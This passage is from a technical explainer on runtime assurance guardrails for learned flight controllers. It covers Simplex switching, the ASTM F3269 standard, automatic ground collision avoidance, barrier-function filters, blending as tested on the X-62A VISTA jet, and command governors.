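3. The monitor tests whether the backup could still stop the drone in time from there. It could not, because the drone would be a metre too close.
4. The switch disconnects the learned controller and connects the backup, which brakes.
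5. A separate rule determines when the learned controller gets the drone back, if it ever does.

The monitor's check depends on what the backup can do, not on whether the learned controller's plan is good, so a better backup gives the learned controller more freedom. If the drone could brake twice as hard, it would need 57 metres to stop, and the learned controller could hold its speed for another 45 metres.

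In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control software safely while the system runs. In 2001 Lui Sha applied the idea to aerospace and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same switch for controllers built around large general-purpose models, and stresses that the backup need not be able to do everything the advanced controller does.

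### The aviation standard

ASTM International, a standards body, published a version of Simplex for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021 as F3269-21. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody has assured to aviation standards. This could be a neural network or a purchased autopilot whose source code the buyer can't see. Four assured components surround it. An appendix applies the scheme to ground collision avoidance on a crewed aircraft, with the pilot as the complex function.

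| Component | Function | In ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the vehicle | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks that incoming data are in range and consistent with each other | Checks on flight and terrain data |
| Safety monitor | Detects trouble and selects who should have control | Comparison of the escape path with the terrain |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source, which only the monitor can select | Transfer of control from pilot to autopilot |
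| Recovery function | Supplies a safe command, using only checked data | Autopilot that pulls the aircraft up |

The designer sets two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits the vehicle must never exceed, and the guardrail has failed if the vehicle crosses it. The inner one, the trigger threshold, is where the monitor switches to the recovery function. Ideally, the recovery function brings the vehicle back inside the threshold and the complex function resumes. If the vehicle can't get back inside, or the complex function is still misbehaving, the recovery function can keep control and hold the vehicle safely between the two boundaries.

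The standard doesn't reduce the assurance an aircraft needs. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, the surrounding components must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Engineers benefit because they can apply that level to a small piece of software with a narrow job.

A guardrail protects the vehicle only where some monitor can detect the trouble and some recovery function can deal with it. In the standard's notation,

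D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

where D_M is the set of conditions the monitors cover, D_RF is the set the recovery functions cover, and D_RTA is the overlap. If a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 15 metres per second but its backup can hold a hover only up to 10, the guardrail covers winds up to 10. The designer must keep the aircraft out of the conditions beyond that or build a better backup.

### Testing an inequality or simulating the escape

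A monitor can determine in two ways whether the backup would succeed. An explicit monitor tests an inequality that engineers derived in advance. The drone's stopping-distance check is explicit because the software only has to put the current distance and speed into a formula and check whether the result is negative.

An implicit monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre while the vehicle is operating. In the procedure Hobbs and colleagues describe in their tutorial on runtime assurance, the monitor predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to, then simulates the backup from there for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the command if every simulated state is within the limits and the vehicle can stay in the last one. That last state could be a standstill for a car, a circle in clear air for a fixed-wing aircraft, or a safe orbit for a satellite. Without the requirement on the last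 state, a ten-second simulation could end one second before a collision and still pass.

Explicit monitors need little onboard computing power, but they require a formula for the safe set, and engineers may be unable to find one for a vehicle with many interacting variables. The sets they do find are often much smaller than the true safe set, so the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derived explicit switching conditions that avoided this problem for a neural network controlling a simulated local power grid. The guardrail switched only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, and it kept the grid safe even when attackers tampered with the network's inputs.

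Implicit monitors suit complicated vehicles and changing surroundings, because engineers can update the simulation when the vehicle changes instead of recalculating the whole safe set. However, they depend on accurate predictions, and errors grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre. The simulation also checks only separate points along the path. If an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second and the simulation checks one point each second, the points are 200 metres apart and could miss a ridge 100 metres wide. Shorter time steps or a buffer around the terrain will prevent this.

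Designers can also combine the two. If they can find a small safe set in advance, the simulation only has to show that the backup will reach it. A larger set allows a shorter simulation.

### Recovery and reversionary guardrails

Backups also differ in whether they can continue the mission once the danger has passed. A recovery guardrail averts one danger but cannot resume the mission. The drone's braking controller, for example, can stop it at the fence but cannot continue the survey. A reversionary guardrail has a backup that can finish the mission, usually less well. For the same drone, this backup could be a conventional autopilot that flies the remaining survey lines in a fixed pattern. ASTM similarly allows a recovery function to be "fail safe" or "fail functional".

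A recovery guardrail may preserve little of the mission. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones in which the guardrail ends the flight if the aircraft breaches its geofence, so that it cannot go on to a populated area. This protects people on the ground, but the delivery is not completed. In another of their examples, a light aircraft with a learning autopilot, the human pilot can take over if the assured backup isn't enough and fly the aircraft home.

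Engineers have to verify a reversionary backup for every phase of the mission it might need to complete. As they add abilities, they risk building a second controller that is too complex to trust. A recovery manoeuvre is far easier to analyse because it may have to work for only a few seconds, but something else then has to take over the vehicle. An uncrewed aircraft can therefore use both, with a quick manoeuvre to escape the danger and a plain autopilot to fly home if the learned controller remains untrustworthy. F3269-21 allows for this by requiring the monitor to support transfers from one recovery function to another.

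### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a recovery guardrail with an implicit monitor, has been in service on fighter aircraft for more than a decade. It supervises a human pilot, but its monitor would work the same way with a learned controller.

The system carries a digital map of terrain heights, because measuring height above the ground directly below would not detect a mountain two kilometres away. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now, and compares it with the profile of the ground ahead plus a buffer. The pilot keeps control until the predicted path touches the buffered profile. The autopilot then takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

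The F-16's backup controller has only this one manoeuvre. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify in advance than the best escape calculated for each situation, and it takes less computing. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots also trusted it more because it matched their training.

#### Keeping out of the pilot's way

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and preventing collisions came third. A pull-up at the wrong moment can cause an accident, and pilots will switch off a system that annoys them, losing its protection. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do so.

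The principle "do no harm" led to a list of situations in which the system must not act. It does not pull up when the aircraft is close to a tanker during aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. It also does not act if the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 60 metres per second in level flight must fly at about 134 metres per second to pull five g.

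The system follows "do not interfere" by staying inactive during landings, when the aircraft has to approach the ground. The pilot can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying, or turn the system off. If an AI were flying, the operator would make those two choices.

To find out when an intervention would feel premature, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited before a recovery would have just scraped the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by that point, so a system that intervened later would not be a nuisance.

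#### The record

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives the highest official count found, with 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. It must date from 2019 or later, since it mentions the system's transition to the F-35 that year. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The laboratory also states that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths, but this is a developer's estimate, and the number of saves alone can't confirm it.

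Automatic control matters because a warning works only if somebody responds. The unconscious student over Arizona in 2016 received an automated "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up" before the system recovered the jet. The US Navy's F/A-18s have had only the warning. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the existing system alerts pilots and guides them away from the ground, and the planned upgrade would perform the recovery itself. The Navy and Marine Corps have acknowledged that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes, according to AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel is also about to install Auto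 GCAS on its F-16s.

### Setting the threshold

The trigger has to leave enough height for everything that happens between detection and recovery. Suppose an aircraft is descending over flat ground at 50 metres per second. The guardrail takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and the pull-up then loses another 150 metres before the descent stops. The trigger height is

H = vτ + L + m = 50 × 0.5 + 150 + m = 175 + m

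where v is the rate of descent, τ the delay, L the height lost in the pull-up and m the margin. Without a margin, the aircraft would level out at exactly ground level.

The margin has to cover errors in the inputs and any height lost between checks. If the terrain map could be wrong by 20 metres and the measured height by 10, and the aircraft could fall another 10 between one check and the next, the total is 40 metres. A margin of 50 metres would then be reasonable, and the guardrail would trigger at 225 metres.

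That height is right only for this rate of descent. Losing 150 metres from 50 metres per second corresponds to an average upward acceleration of about 8.3 metres per second squared. With the same acceleration, an aircraft descending at 60 metres per second would lose 30 metres during the delay and 216 in the pull-up, 246 in all. A guardrail with a fixed trigger at 225 metres would let that aircraft hit the ground, so the monitor has to recalculate the threshold as the rate of descent changes.

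A very large margin can make the guardrail intervene when it isn't needed. Suppose that pilots on a training range make many deliberate descents at 50 metres per second and always pull up safely by themselves. The heights at which they start to pull up follow a bell curve centred on 325 metres with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The guardrail makes a false intervention whenever its trigger height is above the height at which the pilot would have started to pull up.

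| Margin | Trigger height | False interventions in 10,000 descents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 225 m | 4 |
| 75 m | 250 m | 62 |
| 100 m | 275 m | 478 |
| 125 m | 300 m | 2,023 |

Doubling the margin from 50 to 100 metres increases false interventions more than a hundredfold. The larger margin adds protection only against errors of more than 50 metres, which this aircraft should rarely have. Better maps and sensors would reduce false interventions by allowing a smaller margin without increasing the risk.

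At this rate of descent, the Auto GCAS criterion of 1.5 seconds would correspond to 75 metres, so the trigger could be no higher than 250 metres. But that criterion is based on the comfort of human pilots, which doesn't apply to a learned controller. The designer would instead have to find out how close to the ground the controller needs to fly to do its job. ASTM leaves the acceptable false alarm rate to the designer, who must choose a threshold that meets it.

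### When switching fails

Even a backup that works correctly can fail to recover the aircraft if the switch happens too late. In the example with the trigger at 225 metres, one extra second of delay uses up the whole 50-metre margin. A busy processor, an old sensor reading or a backup that has to start up before it can issue a command could cause such a delay. ASTM therefore requires the designer to account for all the time from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and to make sure that the backup's output is ready when the backup is selected. In a Simplex design, the backup normally calculates its command continuously, even though the command goes unused for most of the flight.

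Repeated switching, which engineers call chattering, happens when the guardrail returns control too readily. The drone's backup brakes until the stopping distance fits inside the fence again. The learned controller then regains control, heads for the same place and speeds up, so the backup soon has to brake again. The drone may never cross the fence, but the constant switching wears out its actuators and keeps it from making progress. Hobbs and colleagues call a guardrail unlatched if it returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS is latched, because it holds the pull-up until the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain. Other designs wait for a fixed time or for a person's approval.

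In the worst case, the backup cannot recover from the current state. The vehicle may have entered a condition that the engineers never covered, or the backup may have become weaker since they analysed it. If ice on the wings increased the height lost in the pull-up from 150 to 220 metres, and the aircraft lost another 25 metres during the delay, it would need 245 metres to recover. A trigger at 225 metres would be 20 metres too low, so the aircraft would crash even though the monitor switched at the height its designers chose.

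Having more manoeuvres to choose from helps in some of these cases. The related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine, and experimental ground avoidance systems for small drones have three or more. The guardrail can then wait to intervene until only one manoeuvre would still work, which also minimises interventions. But separate backups can conflict, just as limits can, and a monitor that always deals with the most urgent danger may break a less urgent limit. An integrated system can discard any manoeuvre that would avoid one collision by causing another, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer to build.

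Another approach is to accept a command only if the vehicle already has a checked way out. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to avoid having to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Before a command is accepted, the backup computes a complete escape plan from the state the command would lead to, and the monitor simulates that plan. If the plan passes, the monitor accepts the command and stores the plan. If not, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. It therefore always has a usable plan, provided that it started with one and the simulation is accurate.

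Even a neural network can then act as the backup, since a bad plan from it will fail the check. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented every collision. The method depends on an accurate model of the aircraft rather than a proven backup, so it would not help with the ice unless the simulation included icing.

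### Getting control back

The original Simplex architecture avoided chattering by keeping the advanced controller off after one unacceptable command until a person re-enabled it. This is a sensible precaution if the command revealed a serious fault. But a learned controller may perform well for hours and then make one mistake in an unusual situation. Keeping it off after that would leave the vehicle with a backup that may be able to do little more than stop.

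*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for returning control to the network and a way to correct the network while the backup is in control. The paper tests both on a simulated rover that has to reach a target among obstacles. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.2 metres to stop. The required clearance adds 0.2 metres, and gaps between the sensors add 0.01. When the rover is at top speed, the backup therefore takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs five steps at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the network cannot set off the switch again immediately.

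This rule can't make the rover unsafe, because the monitor keeps checking every command after the network resumes control. A poor choice of distance would only cause more switching or leave the slower backup in control for longer. Phan and colleagues found that the exact distance made little difference.

The correction takes place while the backup is driving. The network continues to propose commands in what Phan and colleagues call shadow mode, and a simulation works out where each command would have led. Training then penalises those that would have triggered the switch. In 10,000 runs the backup took over 456 times, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the guardrail from 1,000 starting points, before and after this retraining. The number of runs with a command that would have triggered the switch fell from 100 to 8, and the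 number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the retraining concentrated on situations where the network had gone wrong.

The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the result shows that the network got better at this course but is weaker evidence that it would do better on new ones. In a second experiment, on a simulated artificial pancreas, retraining eliminated dangerous insulin commands in all 1,000 test runs. But the researchers had deliberately undertrained that network, so it had plenty of room to improve.

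They also found that a guardrail can impair the training of the controller it protects. On a simulated balancing task, they trained some networks by replacing each dangerous command with a safe one and having the network learn from the replacement. When tested without the guardrail, those networks issued a dangerous command in every one of 1,000 runs, because they had never learned the consequences of such commands. Networks that were penalized in training for their own dangerous commands issued none.

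The rule for returning control is easier to adopt on an aircraft than retraining the network in flight. The guardrail would still enforce its limits on a retrained network, but the test team's evidence about how well the old network performed and how often the guardrail had to intervene would no longer apply. The aircraft could instead record the rejected commands so that developers could use them to retrain the network on the ground, then test the new version before it flies.

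## Correcting a command without replacing the controller

A switch discards the whole command, even when a small change would have made it safe. For example, the warehouse robot that could not stop in time at 1.2 metres per second only had to slow to 1.0. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a safety filter as making only the smallest correction that safety requires.

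### A floor in one dimension

Take an aircraft that must stay above a minimum altitude. Let h be its height above that floor in metres and u the commanded climb rate, which is negative in a descent. If the aircraft adopts any commanded rate immediately, then

dh/dt = u

A rule that forbade descent only at h = 0 would be enough on paper. In practice, a guardrail that checks ten times a second would almost never find the aircraft at exactly that height. The rule has to apply higher up as well, and to tighten as the aircraft gets lower. The simplest way is to make the permitted rate of descent proportional to the remaining height:

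u ≥ −γh

With γ at 0.2 per second, an aircraft 100 metres above the floor may descend at up to 20 metres per second, and one 10 metres above it may descend at up to 2. At the floor, it may not descend at all. Even an aircraft that always descends as fast as the rule allows will not reach the floor, because its height above the floor follows h(t) = h(0)e^(−0.2t). Starting from 100 metres, it is at about 14 metres after 10 seconds and 2 metres after 20.

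The filter sends on the greater of the requested climb rate and −0.2h, where h is the aircraft's height above the floor in metres. A request to descend at 15 metres per second passes unchanged until the aircraft is 75 metres above the floor. At 50 metres, the filter reduces it to 10 metres per second. Above the floor, requests to climb always pass unchanged. If a gust pushes the aircraft 5 metres below the floor, h is −5 and the filter commands a climb of at least 1 metre per second, so the same formula brings the aircraft back towards the floor.

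If the designer chooses a large γ, the filter lets the aircraft approach the limit quickly and brakes it late, while a small γ makes the filter act earlier and more gently. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a version of this rule for a guardrail that works in time steps, in which the margin may shrink by at most a fraction s at each step. With ten checks a second, a γ of 0.2 corresponds to an s of 0.02. If s is 1, the vehicle may use up its whole margin in one step, and the filter only checks that the next state is inside the limit.

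### The general condition and the nearest safe command

Most vehicles have several state variables and several commands. Engineers usually describe their motion as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) is how the state would change without any command and g(x) is the effect of the command. The margin h(x) is again positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The floor rule then becomes

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

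The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, since ∇h(x) lists how much h responds to each state variable. On the right, α can be any continuous function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero, such as γh. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, at least one command within the actuators' limits meets this condition.

Usually many commands meet it, and the filter has to find the one closest to the request:

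minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to the condition above

Here u_des is the command the controller proposed. The condition is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

For example, a drone is 20 metres south of a geofence when its learned controller requests 8 metres per second north and 6 east. With γ at 0.2, the northward speed may be at most 4 metres per second, so the nearest safe command is 4 north and 6 east. The drone keeps flying east while approaching the fence more slowly, whereas switching to a Simplex backup would have stopped it. The designer can add a second fence or a speed limit as another inequality in the same calculation.

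Filters of this kind already protect the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers upload code to drive small robots. As Hobbs and colleagues explain in their tutorial, the staff could not feasibly verify every uploaded program, so a filter prevents collisions whatever the code commands. The robots are an easy case because the safety calculation treats them as able to move immediately in any direction.

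*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) warns that conflicting limits, weak actuators or large safety margins may leave the filter with no allowable command, and that a solver that finishes late is as bad as one that fails. If the vehicle's response is not linear in the command, the calculation is no longer a quadratic program and its worst-case running time is difficult to bound. The tutorial therefore recommends having a backup controller ready for when the filter finds no solution.

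A filter can also keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from completing its task. If a drone's destination lies directly behind a no-fly zone and its controller keeps commanding it to fly straight ahead, the nearest safe command may be to hover at the edge indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, as well as cases where the filtered vehicle repeats the same loop. The filter considers only the next step, so the planner still has to find a way round.

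### Why actuator limits make safe sets hard to compute

The floor rule assumed that the aircraft changes its climb rate instantly, but a real aircraft needs time to pull out of a descent. At 500 metres above the floor, the rule permits a descent at 100 metres per second. If the aircraft can accelerate upwards at no more than 8 metres per second squared, levelling out from that speed takes at least 100² ÷ (2 × 8) = 625 metres, so it could comply with the rule at that height and still go through the floor.

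The margin has to include the height the pull-up will use, just as the drone's margin to its geofence included its stopping distance. With z for the height above the floor, v for the rate of descent and a for the greatest upward acceleration,

h(x) = z − v²/2a

The command u is now an upward acceleration, and during a descent the barrier condition works out as

u ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

At 60 metres per second, the pull-up uses 225 metres. When the aircraft is 500 metres up, h is 275 and the filter requires an acceleration of only 0.7 metres per second squared. At 300 metres it requires 6, and at 225 metres the full 8. Inside the safe set, the formula never requires more acceleration than the aircraft can deliver.

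That formula was easy to find because the aircraft moved along one line with a constant limit on its acceleration. A manoeuvring jet can roll, pitch and turn, and each motion changes what the others can achieve. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that an exact method can solve an equation for the best achievable outcome from every state, but that the computation becomes infeasible as variables are added. On a grid with 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 states to evaluate, and eight give 10¹⁶.

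### An implicit safe set

The usual way round this is to simulate a backup manoeuvre from the vehicle's current state, as an implicit Simplex monitor does. The monitor needs only a yes or no from the simulation. A method that corrects commands gradually needs to know how much room is left, so it extracts a number:

h_I(x) = min{ smallest h along the simulated path, h_b at its end }

The first term is the smallest margin to any limit during the manoeuvre. The second, h_b, is how far the final state lies inside a small set already known to be safe, such as level flight away from the boundary. If h_I is positive, the manoeuvre keeps the vehicle within every limit and ends inside that set. The states where h_I is at least zero form an implicit safe set, which nobody has to write down as a formula.

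A conventional filter must also calculate how each possible command would change h_I, which takes a lot of computation. It must track how a small change in each state variable now would affect every variable later in the manoeuvre. This adds 64 quantities to the simulation for an eight-variable aircraft model and 169 for a 13-variable drone. According to *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), small racing drones do not carry enough computing power for the full method.

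### Blending

Blending avoids that calculation by mixing the requested command with the backup's command:

u = (1 − λ)·u_desired + λ·u_backup

λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

Here h is the implicit margin h_I. Far inside the safe set, λ is close to 0 and the request passes almost unchanged, while at the edge λ is exactly 1 and the backup has full control. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) calls λ a regulation function, and β sets how smoothly the mix changes.

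To work one case, let the controller request a descent of 10 metres per second while the backup commands a climb of 5, with β at 0.05 per metre. For simplicity, h is just the height above the floor. At 20 metres, λ = e^(−1) = 0.37, so

u = 0.63 × (−10) + 0.37 × 5 = −4.5

and the aircraft descends at 4.5 metres per second. The same calculation at other heights gives:

| Height above the floor | λ | Resulting command |
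|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.05 | Descend at 9.3 m/s |
| 20 m | 0.37 | Descend at 4.5 m/s |
| 8 m | 0.67 | Fly level |
| 0 m | 1 | Climb at 5 m/s |

If the controller keeps commanding the same descent, the aircraft settles at about 8 metres, a height nobody chose, because the two commands cancel there. Jäger and colleagues list such cancellations among the reasons blended systems are hard to certify, since engineers have to analyse a combined command that neither controller would have produced alone.

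Blending also alters commands that were already safe. At 60 metres, the earlier filter would allow a descent of up to 12 metres per second and leave the request for 10 unchanged, but blending reduces it. At 5 metres, blending would cut a requested climb of 10 metres per second to about 6. A larger β confines these effects to a thinner layer near the floor but makes the handover more abrupt.

### The VISTA flight tests

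As far as Singletary and colleagues could establish, researchers had tried barrier functions on fixed-wing aircraft only in simulation before 2024. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) demonstrated both tasks on simulated aircraft, but left formal treatment of actuator limits and all hardware tests to future work. Work on small drones was further ahead, and a blended filter had kept one inside a geofence at more than 100 kilometres per hour.

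In September 2024, Singletary's team took the blending method to the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing advanced autonomy software. They worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, and published the results in March 2026. The campaign covered 14 test points in five flights. (Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that turns such methods into products.)

A human pilot supplied all the commands that the system checked. VISTA can fly under an AI, but no AI flew it in these tests.

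#### The model and the backup

The guardrail predicted the jet's motion with a much simplified model. It treated the aircraft as a point mass and tracked eight variables: three angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor, which is the g-force on the aircraft. The model left out wind and assumed that the jet always pointed in its direction of travel. It also assumed that the roll rate and load factor approached their commanded values smoothly, without overshooting.

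The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction was shorter. It leads away from a geofence and, by holding altitude, respects a floor and a ceiling too. The radius of such a turn is

R = V²/(g tan φ)

where V is the airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, for example, it is about 2.4 kilometres, so the guardrail has to begin well before the fence. The engineers tuned the manoeuvre in simulation and with comments from pilots on how it felt.

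#### What happened in flight

The first limit required the load factor to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. The guardrail enforced it by clamping, which replaces any command outside the range with the nearest permitted value. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4 g, the command sent to the jet stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor overshot them by fractions of a g. This happened because the real actuators' response is more complicated than the response used in the model.

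For the altitude test, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried for a while to push through the ceiling, then through the floor. The jet stayed between the two. λ remained below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly to zero when the pilot turned away from the ceiling.

The geofence test required the guardrail to coordinate roll and pull. The jet flew straight at the fence, and after about 25 seconds the guardrail's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's. The guardrail banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot tried to roll aggressively towards the fence for about the next 25 seconds, but λ stayed close to 1 and the jet held its course.

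Later flights combined the limits. In one, the pilot dived towards the corner where the fence met the floor, and the guardrail banked the jet to about 60 degrees while pitching it up. In another, the guardrail enforced the fence, floor and g-limits together and banked the jet to 75 degrees. By the model's formula, level flight at that angle takes 3.9 g, so the jet had almost no capacity left to climb under its 4 g limit. The longest test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break the limits.

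#### Reading the result

Singletary and colleagues report a "100% success rate" on the test points. Their account supports this for the altitude and geofence limits, but it holds for the g-limits only if small overshoots are acceptable, because 4.2 g violates a hard limit of 4 g. They propose either a margin on the clamped command or a better actuator model. The margin is easy to add. If the overshoot never exceeds 0.3 g, a clamp at 3.7 g would keep the measured value from exceeding 4 g.

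The jet also bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. As it approached a limit, λ rose and the backup pushed it away. That lowered λ, and the pilot's command brought the jet back. A blending function that took control more firmly would reduce the oscillation, but the team had prioritized leaving the pilot some authority there. An operator supervising an AI might well choose the firmer function, since there would be no pilot to object to losing control for a few seconds.

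Near the floor, the guardrail acted earlier than necessary, which reduced the airspace in which the pilot could fly freely. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model did not include changes in airspeed, and none of the limits covered airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

The results are less certain to hold for an AI. The method does not use information about who or what produced a command, and pilots trying to break the limits are a demanding test. But a neural network can reverse its command from one check to the next, faster than a person can move a stick. The mathematical proof assumes that a small change in the aircraft's state never causes a sudden jump in the requested command, and AIAA's task force worried that neural networks could produce such jumps. Fourteen successes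 are also too few to establish a low failure rate. The flights are good evidence that blending works on a fast, full-sized aircraft with a crude model, but only indirect evidence about AI pilots.

### Command governors

A command governor (or reference governor) adjusts the target given to a controller, whereas filters and blending change the controller's output.

An aircraft at 500 metres might receive a request to descend to 320, with a floor at 310. A check that only compares the target with the floor would pass the request. But if the autopilot overshoots each altitude change by 10%, the 180-metre descent will take the aircraft 18 metres too far, to 302. A governor that accounts for the overshoot first sets a target of 330, which takes the aircraft no lower than 313. Once the aircraft has settled, the governor lowers the target to 320, and the second overshoot is only a metre.

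*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for this approach. Engineers tune a flight controller so that the aircraft responds quickly and remains stable, and a filter on the controller's output changes that response whenever it intervenes. Many controllers also add up their past errors and correct more strongly the longer an error lasts. If a filter limits the command, the sum keeps growing, and the controller may overcorrect abruptly when the filter stops intervening.

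Their alternative applies a barrier condition to the target, using a combined model of the controller and vehicle. In simulations of a missile flying at 914 metres per second, it kept the angle of attack within limits during aggressive manoeuvres. The protection itself would still need evidence, but they argue that engineers could add it to an existing aircraft without recertifying the flight controller, because the controller does not change.

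A governor works only if engineers can predict how the controller will respond to a target. They can do this for a conventional autopilot, but generally not for a neural network in its place. A governor in front of the network would also not detect the network's own bad commands. The natural place for a governor is therefore between a learned planner and a conventional autopilot, such as between the mission autonomy and flight autonomy of the Air Force's uncrewed jets.

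### Choosing between them

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, measured the computing cost of switching and filtering on the same simulated task. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approached another under a speed limit that tightened with distance, from several metres per second a kilometre away to 0.2 at contact. Its controller was aggressive and ignored the limit. All four versions of the guardrail kept the spacecraft safe, with these average computing times relative to the fastest:

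| | Safe set known as a formula | Safe set found by simulating the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1 | 11.31 |
| Filtering | 3.25 | 13.33 |

Simulating the backup took far more computation than optimising the command, even though each simulated manoeuvre lasted only 5 seconds. The simulation-based switching method also switched rapidly back and forth between controllers, while both filters intervened smoothly. Dunlap and colleagues recommend filtering for operational use when the computer can handle it, and switching when processing power is scarce.

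Jäger and colleagues prefer the opposite approach. They say that filters chatter too, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn the constraint on and off. Noise and tuning probably explain the disagreement. In the floor example, an altitude error of 1 metre changes the permitted descent rate by 0.2 metres per second when γ is 0.2, but by 5 metres per second when γ is 5. Dunlap's simulation had no such noise. Jäger and colleagues were also arguing for their own Simplex design, which calculates recoverable regions in advance and selects the relevant ones during operation. Its decisions on a mobile robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available.

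What a guardrail can access can determine the choice of method before performance is considered. In their spacecraft framework, Hobbs and colleagues say that a guardrail limited to waypoints can only switch or act as a governor. Some governors run about as fast as barrier-function filters, according to *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026). *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) combines several limits into one margin and updates the target with a formula, without solving an optimisation problem.

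| Method | The guarantee depends on | Computing cost | Disruption | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | A backup that can recover from every state in the safe set | Lowest with a formula, much higher with simulation | Discards the whole command and may chatter | Any level where a backup can take over |
| Filtering | A safe command existing at every step, and the solver finding it in time | One optimisation per step, plus any simulation | Smallest change to each command, but can upset a tuned controller | Low-level commands |
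| Blending | An accurate simulation of the backup | A simulation per step, with no optimisation | Gradual, but starts early and may oscillate | Low-level commands, in the same form from both controllers |
| Command governor | An accurate model of the controller and vehicle together | Low with a formula, higher with optimisation | Slower progress to the target, with the inner controller unchanged | Targets or waypoints |

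Every guarantee in the table also depends on the limits the designer wrote down. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, examined how a neural network with a barrier-function filter could satisfy US military airworthiness criteria. They concluded that the proof behind the filter can partly replace direct verification of the network, but only for hazards that the barrier functions represent. A certifier would want signed-off limits, reviewed models of the vehicle and its disturbances, a checked derivation of each function, and an analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all of them at once. On VISTA, even perfect evidence of this kind for the floor and the fence would not have covered the loss of airspeed.

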